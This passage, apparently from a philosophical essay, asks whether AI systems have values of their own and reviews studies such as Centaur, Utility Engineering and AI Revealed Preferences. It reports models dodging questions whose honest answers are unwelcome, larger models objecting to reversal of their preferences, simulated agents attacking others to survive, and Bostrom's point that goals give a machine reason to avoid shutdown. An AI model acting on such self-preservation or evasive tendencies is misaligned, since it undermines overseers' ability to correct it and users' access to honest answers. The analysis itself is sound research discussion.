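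The origin of a value can still give a person a reason to re-examine it, for instance if she finds that she distrusts strangers mainly because this once protected her ancestors from disease. For a very simple creature, the only way to say what its behaviour is for may be to ask what it did for the creature's ancestors. A moth circling a lamp, for example, cannot report whether it is seeking light or using it to steer. People can reflect on what they want and change it, so the history of a motive settles much less about what their behaviour is for.

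This also affects step 5. Evolution and her parents gave the fasting woman many of her aims, so the fact that engineers give artificial systems theirs is not enough to show that those aims are not the systems' own, though people often think it is. If her concern for prisoners is her own because of what she now does with it, such as endorsing and questioning it, then someone who denies that a machine could have values of its own has to show that the machine cannot do the same, or that it lacks something else, such as needs or feelings.

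## Whether a machine can copy human choices without having values

A machine that valued nothing might still choose what people would choose. If step 2 of the argument is about results, such a machine would refute it. Nobody could write out a complete list of the fasting woman's decisions, but researchers now have a more practical alternative in a language model trained on records of what thousands of people chose.

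### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. In one example, someone chooses between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, which is Kahneman and Tversky's gamble with smaller numbers.

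Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. A collection of specialised psychological models scored 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Some of these specialised models explicitly assign values to options, including a version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory and several programs that learn what each option is worth from its rewards.

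The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in the cover story with magic carpets. Another offered three uncertain options, whereas the training data had included experiments with either two options or more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not include.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
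|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Guessing evenly among three options would give each 33 per cent, so the specialised model in the third row had learned very little that carried over.

In these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from the real choices they had already made. Generating a whole series of choices is harder because the model has to build on its own earlier choices, including any odd ones. Centaur did this well in a game about when to explore an unfamiliar option, averaging 54.1 points where people averaged 52.8. In a set of economic games, it predicted people correctly 64 per cent of the time but artificial players only 35 per cent of the time, so it had learned something about people in particular.

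### Whether Centaur follows the task

Someone who has pressed the left button six times in a row will probably press it again, and one can predict this without knowing what the buttons do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when the transcript did not describe a task.

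Liu and Ding ran a similar test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four with the instructions removed, and on two with everything removed except the choices. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, which Centaur mostly ignored. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared the model to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers without understanding the material.

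Centaur's failure to follow the order to answer J is less revealing than it seems, because its task was to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript showed participants who had plainly not answered J every time. A sensible human reader would have ignored the order too. Centaur also predicted choices better from the original transcripts than from any of the altered ones, so it was using at least some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

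The fullest test so far is in Oh and Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data as Centaur, but did not test Centaur itself. For eight of these models, they removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing was left. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of that advantage. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing.

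So these models were not relying only on past choices. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that only lacked information could guess evenly and do no worse than chance, so the vague transcripts must also have misled the models.

Oh and Gobet then shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and earlier sets had no bearing on the next. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions for this experiment, as it should. The models were less accurate on experiments outside their training data. All fourteen beat the best ordinary language model in the study on familiar experiments, but only three did on eighteen new ones.

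Other critics looked for behaviour no person would show. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when a reward moved from one option to another, Centaur sometimes never switched to the new one. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, it kept using old rules much more than people do, and a specialised model predicted people better. According to O'Grady (2025), critics also found that Centaur could recall far more digits than humans can and respond faster than any human.

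These failures show that Centaur does not fully match people even in its behavior. Many of them look fixable, but a later model with a normal memory for digits would not necessarily make choices for human reasons.

### Later work by Centaur's makers

The closest Centaur's makers have come to a reply is helping to assemble a larger collection of transcripts, with 208,021 participants, described in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On tasks in this collection that Centaur wasn't trained on, it predicted people's responses moderately better than Llama did. This is evidence that Centaur learned something general from its training, but it doesn't show what that is.

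*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters that does nothing except write to and read from a set of memories. It stores the difference between its input and what its memory led it to expect, and gradually forgets. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although some of those studies were probably new to Centaur and not to CORE. When Binz and Schulz let CORE generate choices, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original experimenters had found in people, including 10 of the 11 involving learning from rewards.

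CORE has no component dedicated to working out what an option is worth. (The "value" in its equations is just the name for whatever the model stores.) This counts against the idea that a designer has to build in value assignment to get human-like choices. But CORE may still assign value. Its transcripts report the points people won, and it may have learned to predict their next choices by treating options that earned more points as better. If so, it assigns value in the same thin sense as a chess program.

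CORE did worst on language and social judgement. It missed, for example, an effect in which people's answers to a moral dilemma depend on its wording. Binz and Schulz suggest that such tasks need knowledge from outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks. The fasting woman's decision also depends heavily on such knowledge.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Many researchers use ordinary language models in place of human participants, for example to find out which of several messages is most persuasive before paying for a real survey. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues suggests that the most convenient models are not the best ones for this. Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it further as a helpful assistant. In three families of models, the second stage made models slightly worse at predicting what people choose. In one family, Qwen, this decline grew over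 successive generations, even as the first-stage models got better.

A likely reason is that the second stage rewards correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones. So a more capable assistant does not necessarily copy people better. Giving the model details about a participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to how well it predicted that individual.

Even a close match can be less impressive than it looks. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, each of which measured how much a message or other treatment changed people's answers. Across 156 comparisons, the predicted and actual changes correlated strongly (0.81), and 58 of the predictions were close enough to pass a standard test of equivalence. But many treatments have small effects,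 so always predicting no change would have passed on 42 of the same 58 comparisons.

That leaves 16 comparisons on which GPT-4 passed and the prediction of no change failed. Shao and colleagues calculated that a model that did not respond to the treatments would do this on only one or two comparisons by chance. GPT-4 had therefore learned something about how people respond, but far less than its 58 passes suggest.

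They also had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, play the participants in two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The model matched the effect on people's intentions in three of four comparisons, but a prediction of no effect would have matched all four. The information changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but the model's answers by only 0.065. Someone who checked only intentions might have concluded that the model responded to the information as people do.

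### ValuePilot

Centaur and CORE have no explicit list of anyone's values. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that has such a list and found that it matched people's decisions more closely than general language models did.

The first stage produces training data. GPT-4 writes household scenarios with about ten possible actions each, and scores every action from −1 to +1 on six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. After automatic checks and human review, Luo and colleagues had 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

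In the second stage, a small network learns to give such scores to new scenarios. The system then combines the scores with weights, from 0 to 1, for how much each value matters to a particular person. It compares the actions in pairs and ranks them. A simplified version would multiply each score by its weight and add the results. For example, exploring a dark cellar might score +0.8 for curiosity and −0.4 for security, while locking the door might score 0 for curiosity and +0.6 for security.

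| Person | Weight on curiosity | Weight on security | Exploring | Locking the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.12 | 0.54 |

The system would predict that Anna explores the cellar and Ben locks the door.

To test ValuePilot, Luo and colleagues asked 40 people to rate the six values and then rank the possible actions in 11 scenarios. ValuePilot's rankings overlapped with theirs by 73.2 per cent on average. The best general model, GPT-5, reached 69.2 per cent after receiving the same ratings and examples from two other people. ValuePilot picked a person's first choice 46.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 38.0 per cent. A random ranking of ten actions would score 55 per cent for overlap. Relative to that baseline, ValuePilot's 4-point lead is a fair-sized improvement, but both systems are still far from a full match.

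When Luo and colleagues removed the personal weights, the overlap fell to 61.1 per cent. The weights were the system's only information about each person, so almost any method would have done worse without them, and the drop doesn't show that choosing as people do requires values. A better comparison would give another system equally useful information about the same people, such as their past choices, but no list of values.

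The experiment also favoured values, because Luo and colleagues asked participants to rank the actions in light of the values they had just rated. This may have made their choices more consistent with those values than they would be at home. In an earlier version of the paper, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the artificial scenarios may not carry over to more complicated situations. ValuePilot is good evidence that six weights usefully describe how people differ, but it doesn't show that people use such weights when they choose, or that a machine would have to.

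### A predictor that acts on its predictions

ValuePilot's weights represent the values of the person whose choices it predicts. If someone let it act on its rankings, it is unclear whether it would have values of its own or only a description of that person's. The question is clearer for an imaginary system that predicts those choices perfectly.

Suppose a system has correctly predicted every choice the fasting woman has made for five years. She becomes too ill to manage her affairs and gives it control of her bank account. From then on, it does whatever it predicts she would do. On the first of the month it sends £50 to a prisoners' charity, as she would have done.

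The system might assign value itself, and send the money because it rates better treatment for prisoners above the other things £50 could buy. It might instead represent her values without sharing them, as an executor can carry out a will that he thinks is foolish. Or it might do neither, and have only recorded that she sends £50 on the first of each month.

Allowing a machine to act does not by itself show whether it has values. A weather forecast can control a garden sprinkler without wanting the lawn to be green. A system that calculates how much each option is worth to the person it copies, and picks the highest, does assign worth to options, but it need not judge anything to be good.

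So far the three systems have behaved identically, but some new situations would separate them.

| New situation | Records her past choices | Represents her values | Values prisoners' welfare itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity turns out to be a fraud | Keeps giving | Stops | Stops |
| An argument convinces her that the cause is mistaken | Keeps giving | Stops once it learns of her change of mind | Keeps giving, unless the argument convinces it too |
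| It starts working for a prison governor who opposes the charity | Copies the governor's past choices | Acts on the governor's values | Still favours prisoners where it can |

The fraud situation resembles the experiments in which a rat's food loses its value, because it tests whether the system's behaviour depends on what giving achieves. The other two situations test whose values are involved by changing what she wants or whom the system serves.

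Someone might object that the system that represents her values also has a value of its own, which is to do what she would do. To test this separately, suppose the system could make her easier to predict by hiding news that might change her mind. It would have a reason to hide the news if it valued accurate prediction for its own sake, but not if its predictions simply trigger its actions.

A system with a complete list of a person's decisions about giving would stop giving whenever she would. To find out how the system worked, one would have to test it on a different task or look inside it.

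Centaur does not seem to value the outcomes itself. It predicts whichever participant the transcript describes, and there is no sign that it favours one participant's aims when it predicts another. It is less clear whether it represents what people want or mainly continues their habits, and this may vary between tasks. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that similar models use what people saw and won. But when Centaur keeps choosing an option that no longer gives rewards, it behaves like the system that keeps giving to the fraud.

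### What matching choices can reveal about process

A match between a machine's choice and a person's is stronger evidence of how the machine chooses when other processes would be less likely to produce it. Suppose a system that tracks what options are worth would match people's choices 90 per cent of the time in any situation, while a system that copies past patterns would match them 90 per cent of the time in familiar situations but only 60 per cent in new ones. Both systems are equally likely to produce a match in a familiar situation, so even ten million such matches would not help tell them apart. A match in a new situation is 1.5 times as likely from the first system, so ten independent matches in new situations would favour it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

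This is why Centaur's results on magic carpets and three options are better evidence of how it works than its many more successes with familiar experiments. But ruling out one process leaves others possible, as Binz and colleagues illustrate with their own case study. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, and then Centaur's predictions, to search for a simple rule to explain the choices. They arrived at a blend of two rules, taking the product with more positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. The blend fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. It can be written in a few lines, whereas Centaur has 70 billion parameters, so they presumably reach the same answers in very different ways.

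*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this point. They describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. A serious theory of memory rules out some possibilities, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. A model like Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories as readily as it predicts real people. Centaur's failure to predict artificial players does not answer this objection, which concerns what it could have learned from different data.

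Researchers can learn more by looking inside a system. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting the brain activity of 94 people playing a game. By this measure, training on choices alone made the model somewhat more like a brain. But two systems can carry similar information and use it differently, and Orr and colleagues consider the match to the brain speculative. A better test would copy the experiments in which researchers changed monkeys' choices with an electric current. If researchers found a quantity inside Centaur that seemed to track the worth of an option, they could raise it and check whether Centaur became more likely to choose that option.

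## Whether present AI systems have values of their own

Centaur predicts the behavior of whichever person its transcript describes, so it is a poor system in which to look for a machine's own values. Language models used as assistants are better candidates. They answer questions, write code and buy things on websites, and they often have some room to choose how. Step 5 of the argument is that such systems have no values of their own. A common reason for believing this is that engineers decide what a system pursues by choosing what to reward during training.

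### Reward and what a trained system pursues

Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. Textbooks often describe the result as an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this description is usually wrong.

Turner's first example is someone who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mainly becomes more inclined to seek out pizza and friends. Similarly, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later works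 out what the button does, it still has no history of acting to get the button pressed. It may have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press the button and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

Turner agrees that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

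In a 2023 post, Campolo disagrees with part of this. Campolo accepts that people are not simple reward maximisers, but thinks many reinforcement learning programs are. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods, under certain conditions, eventually reach the best possible policy for a given reward. Turner had already argued that real agents don't meet these conditions. The proofs assume that the learner explores everything, and a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. They therefore don't show that a real agent must eventually seek out a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

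The two descriptions often predict the same behaviour. If a designer puts reward in one corner of a room and the robot reliably goes there, saying that the robot maximises reward does little harm. The predictions differ when someone moves the reward out of the corner. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser that had to choose between getting reward and completing the task would reliably choose the reward.

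Campolo argued that people don't simply stimulate the reward systems of their own brains because their values compete with their drives. Turner thinks people learn to care about things such as dogs through reinforcement, and that these learned concerns then count against a life of pure stimulation. If Turner is right, training by reward could give a machine values in roughly the way people get theirs. But he limits the claim to methods that adjust a program's tendencies directly, without a model of the world, and had not analysed programs that start out as language models. He also concedes that most people, unless very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat it without the pleasure.

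The forum post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric from a target state. When engineers train a robot, the reward is the metric they use to improve it, while a tidy room may be the state that the trained robot acts to reach. Engineers choose the metric but influence the target only indirectly, so one has to look at what a trained system chooses to learn what its target is.

### Whether models rank outcomes consistently

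In the least demanding sense, a "value" is the worth of an option. A chess program assigns worth to positions, but only because its programmers designed it to. A language model has no built-in list of worths, so it is more interesting if its choices fit one.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped, because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

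To turn the answers into numbers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If the parrot has an average of 2, a kayak has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. A good fit means that one set of numbers accounts for choices between very different things.

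The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than the pairs alone, because the utilities also predicted answers to a different kind of question. As with the first recordings from monkeys, though, finding a quantity that tracks worth does not show that the system uses it to choose.

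Some of the rankings were unpleasant. The researchers estimated that ten American lives had roughly the same utility as one Japanese life for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fitted a utility curve, *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, for each group of people, where *N* is a number of lives. For example, if *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 0 for Japan and −2.3 for the United States, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

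### What happens when the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because it had to choose between them. They asked it to compare lives from 11 countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, it favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair.

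This makes it hard to accept the ranking as a plain statement of what the model values. Still, the rate of ten to one suggests a stronger leaning than a habit of breaking ties, such as always taking the left of two identical cups without thinking it is worth more. If GPT-4o were only breaking ties, one extra life on the other side should have been enough to change its answer. The rate comes from fitted curves, while Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, so the two results do not contradict each other directly. The neutral answer may also reflect training to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. GPT-4o seems to have tended to treat lives equally when that was an option and to rank them otherwise.

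Khan and colleagues found that smaller changes also affected models' answers. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a simulated hiring task, where models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, asking the models for reasons before their ratings also produced large shifts.

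Forced choices between outcomes seem to be more robust. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. So whether a model looks consistent depends partly on the kind of test, and it would be a mistake to generalise from either result to everything a model says about values.

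### Better and worse versions of the same thing

A set of numbers can fit a model's past choices without predicting new ones. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A parrot, for instance, might range from sick and aggressive to healthy and affectionate. If a model prefers an ordinary parrot to a kayak, it should prefer a better parrot to the kayak.

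After checking the versions for flaws, the researchers kept 100 ladders, each a series of versions ordered from worse to better. They had models choose between each rung and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per outcome, and counted how often a model chose the rung. A ladder passed if this rate never fell as the rungs improved. On average, 59.5 per cent of ladders passed. The models did understand the ladders, because they picked the better of two rungs from the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time when comparing them directly.

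Asking the models to reason first usually helped, and size did not.

| Model | Series that pass without reasoning | Series that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini is smaller than GPT-5.4 but did better in both conditions, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone makes preferences more orderly. Series about living things and species also passed far more often than series about religion or personal freedom, perhaps because the models' training text contains more disagreement about religion and freedom.

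The test is stricter than the average suggests, because a series has six steps and fails if any one of them goes down. If each step had an independent 92 per cent chance of not going down, about 61 per cent of series would pass, so a model could get most steps right and still score close to the average. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a model that rejected all seven parrots every time would pass with a rate that stayed at zero. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed unusually little from rung to rung. A high score can therefore reflect either orderly preferences or choices that barely respond to the improvements.

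Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. That seems right, but incoherent choices don't show that a model has no values. People's choices also depend on how a question is worded, and the flat-hunter who went in circles still cared about rent and space. If "values" is taken in the sense of worth, step 5 now looks false of many language models. They rank unlike outcomes much more consistently than chance, though less reliably than the first results implied, and nobody gave them the rankings.

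### Preferences that models act on

A model can say it would prefer a parrot without having to act on that preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers do the tasks the models chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 numbers to Roman numerals. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text, so a general preference for short answers would not explain the gap. The gap was larger in more capable models.

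In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They usually favoured explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. On average, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one without an unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time. A helpful assistant should not avoid these questions, so this behaviour is hard to describe as what the developers wanted.

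Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues called "leisure". The researchers let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to invent questions that would call for similar writing. Most of the free writing was contemplative, on subjects such as memory and attention, and the models may like reflecting on such subjects. But the leisure questions were machine-written, whereas the others came from the website Quora, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. Some of the effect could therefore be a preference for the style of the machine-written questions.

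Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are not an obvious product of training goals. Developers reward models for doing tedious work and presumably want them to do more of it. This fits Turner's view that what a system comes to pursue can differ from what its trainers intended. But the researchers could not test the models before the later stages of training, so they don't know where the preferences came from. Models may have picked up their aversion to dull work from human writing, which is full of complaints about it. That origin would not stop the aversion from being theirs, just as the fasting woman's concern for prisoners is her own even though she got it from her parents.

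If a value is one's own whenever it is stable and characteristic, some models probably have values of their own, though several of the 20 also strongly favored whichever option came first or second. Watson thinks values must also be things one would defend in a calm moment. The results are much weaker evidence of values in that sense, because nobody asked the models whether they would defend avoiding tedious work. A model that called every task equally worthwhile and then chose the shorter list would be more like a person giving in to a habit she disapproves of than a person acting on her values.

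*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises two other studies, both from 2025, that found substantial gaps between what models say and what they do. Wang and colleagues object that one of them, by Zhuojun Gu and colleagues, counted answers to more detailed hypothetical questions as actions. Wang and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved otherwise.

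In 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect, which suggests that the models' stated preferences are at best weak motives. If a person says she would love a holiday, offering her one usually makes her try harder. The models were more like the patients with auto-activation deficit, who reacted to larger sums of money but did not squeeze harder to win them.

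### Shopping with someone else's values

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that act on websites by clicking, searching and filling in forms. They built copies of six kinds of site and set 14 tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight and choosing a restaurant. Four agents did the tasks with no guidance, with a value such as tradition or frugality, or with a narrower preference such as vegan food. They analysed 427 completed runs.

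Without guidance, the agents tended to choose cheap and popular products. The milk they bought was on average at the 28th percentile of the available prices, the headphones at the 9th and the shoes at the 42nd. When price did not settle the choice, they often relied on ratings or bestseller badges. The researchers describe this as frugality and conformity. There were only 55 such runs, about one for each agent on each task, so the pattern is only suggestive. A simpler explanation is that an agent buying cheap headphones for a stranger may be guessing what most customers want rather than acting on a preference of its own.

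Agents whose instructions included a value usually named it and looked for things on the page that would satisfy it. One agent, whose instructions described a customer called Sarah who valued tradition, reasoned that it should look for family-owned or long-established cafés and searched the descriptions for them. Agents given a value also tended to compare more items and discuss trade-offs, such as environmental responsibility against price, while those given a narrower preference more often applied a filter and stopped.

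Naming a value did not guarantee that agents acted on it. When shopping for frugal customers, agents consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when similar headphones without a badge cost less. Another agent planned to look for traditional cafés, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. GPT-4o agents with a value averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with promotional badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. The badges appeared on only six tasks, and some tasks are naturally shorter, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task type.

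An agent that reasons from Sarah's love of tradition uses a description of her values to choose, much as an executor carries out a will he may think foolish. This is real weighing and meets much of step 1, but nothing in the study suggests that the agents cared about tradition when they were not choosing for Sarah. All four agents date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may be harder to distract with a badge. That would make them better at serving Sarah's values, but it would not show whether they had values of their own.

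### Survival behaviour without a drive

A machine with survival drives but no values would presumably protect itself whatever else was at stake. In two simulations from 2025, researchers studied how language models behave when their simulated lives are in danger.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami had language models control agents in a world based on Sugarscape, an older simulation of a society living off scattered resources. The agents used up energy, died when it reached zero, and could gather, share, attack or reproduce. The researchers did not program them to survive. When resources were plentiful, the agents shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, agents run by the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from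 100 to 33 per cent when the route led through deadly poison.

*The Odyssey of the Fittest*, by Dylan Waldner and Risto Miikkulainen, used a text adventure in which three kinds of agent chose actions to stay alive. Two were small networks that the researchers trained in different ways, and the third was GPT-4o. The researchers scored how ethical the choices were. The agents' ethical behaviour became less predictable as the danger grew, though GPT-4o survived better and behaved more consistently than the other two. The researchers built self-preservation into the task, so the game tests how agents weigh survival against ethics, but not whether they would seek survival unprompted.

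The behaviour in Sugarscape may resemble a survival instinct because language models are trained on many stories in which hungry characters fight and sensible ones avoid poison, and the model is continuing the story in the usual way. Another explanation would apply even to a machine that had been trained on no stories.

Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any goal that extends into the future gives an agent a reason to continue existing, because it can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. Suppose a machine's only goal is that a warehouse full of parcels gets sorted, and the chance of this is 95 per cent if the machine keeps running and 40 per cent if it stops. The machine has a good reason to keep running even if it does not value its own existence.

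If a newer machine will take over when this one stops, and has a 99 per cent chance of finishing the job, the same goal now gives the first machine a reason to stop. Hunger doesn't depend on a goal in this way, since the fasting woman stays hungry even when she is sure that eating would harm her cause. So one can test for a drive by arranging things so that survival no longer helps with any of the agent's goals, and checking whether the agent still protects itself. The poison test comes close, but an agent that dies on the way to the treasure never delivers it, so refusing to go could still serve the goal.

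Bostrom avoids the word "drive", which the researcher Stephen Omohundro had used in the phrase "basic AI drives", because he thinks it wrongly suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. Nobody says that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example. They file because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

If a machine protects itself only as a means, it must be pursuing something else that its survival would help to bring about, so it is not acting on survival drives alone. Boden would say that survival could not also be good for the machine, because a computer has no needs. Neither simulation tests whether this is so.

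### Teaching values by giving reasons

One way developers can try to change what a model pursues is to train it on chosen preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who meet to discuss public questions, with members based on US census data. They then tried to replace a model's ranking of outcomes with the assembly's preferences. After this training, the model showed less political bias, including on questions the training had not covered. The method specifies which outcomes the model should prefer but doesn't require it to learn the reasons for preferring them.

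Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a different approach in the constitution it published for them in January 2026. An earlier version was mainly a list of separate principles. The new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the document in training, hoping that a model that has learned the reasons will handle situations that no rule covers. Knowing the reason for a preference helps when circumstances change, as in the example of property law and aeroplanes.

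The effect of giving reasons is hard to isolate because Anthropic trains Claude on a great deal besides the constitution. A model that behaves well may have learned from the explanations, or only from the accompanying examples of good behaviour. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same examples, give the explanations to only one, and test both on cases where the usual rule and the reason for it call for different actions. For instance, if the rule is to keep a secret in order to protect a patient, but keeping it would harm the patient, only a model that uses the reason would be expected to consider revealing it.

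A model that passed would have something close to a guiding value. The value would have come from its developer, but its origin matters less than whether the model could question it.

### Whether models revise their ends on reflection

Campolo claimed in 2023 that AI systems do not choose their tasks by reflecting on what is worth doing. When Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" and some tools, the models did choose their own activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. So Campolo's claim is out of date insofar as it implies that AI systems do not choose their own tasks. But these choices do not show that the models reflected on what was worth doing, since a cat also finds things to do when nobody gives it a task.

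There is reasonable evidence that reasoning changes how models evaluate options. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning and found that five had more orderly preferences with it, though the gain was sometimes small. Khan and colleagues found that asking for reasons shifted the ratings of cover letters. Neither result shows that a model revised an end. In the first study, reasoning may only have helped the models apply preferences they already had. In the second, changing the role in the instructions, such as from hiring manager to career coach, could also shift the ratings, so a shift alone is not evidence of reflection.

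Mazeika and colleagues asked models to evaluate futures in which their present preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to object more to reversals of their stronger preferences. Bostrom would expect something like this from any agent with goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. The result might suggest that models resist revising their ends, though the test gave them no argument for the new preferences. The fasting woman would also dislike hearing that she will one day stop caring about prisoners, but a good reason might still change her mind.

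Bostrom lists cases in which an agent has reason to change even its final goals. It might do so to gain the trust of potential partners, or to free the storage taken up by a goal that hardly ever matters. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. This last case is close to Frankfurt's idea of wanting to be moved by a particular desire, and it comes nearest to what people do when they reflect on their values. In the first two cases, the agent changes a goal to serve other goals, without judging that the old one was mistaken.

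An experimenter could test for revision in a model with an agent that buys food for a company canteen and always chooses the cheapest eggs. Someone gives the agent an argument that the suffering of caged hens matters more than a small saving. If it switches to free-range eggs, it may only have inferred what this person wants, so the experimenter should tell it that the canteen has no view about hens and that it can spend the budget as it sees fit. The experimenter should also give other copies of the agent a bad argument of the same length and confidence, since a system that follows every confident argument is just easily swayed. If the good argument has changed what the agent thinks worth pursuing, it should also affect what the agent buys when nobody mentions hens, such as when it chooses between pork suppliers.

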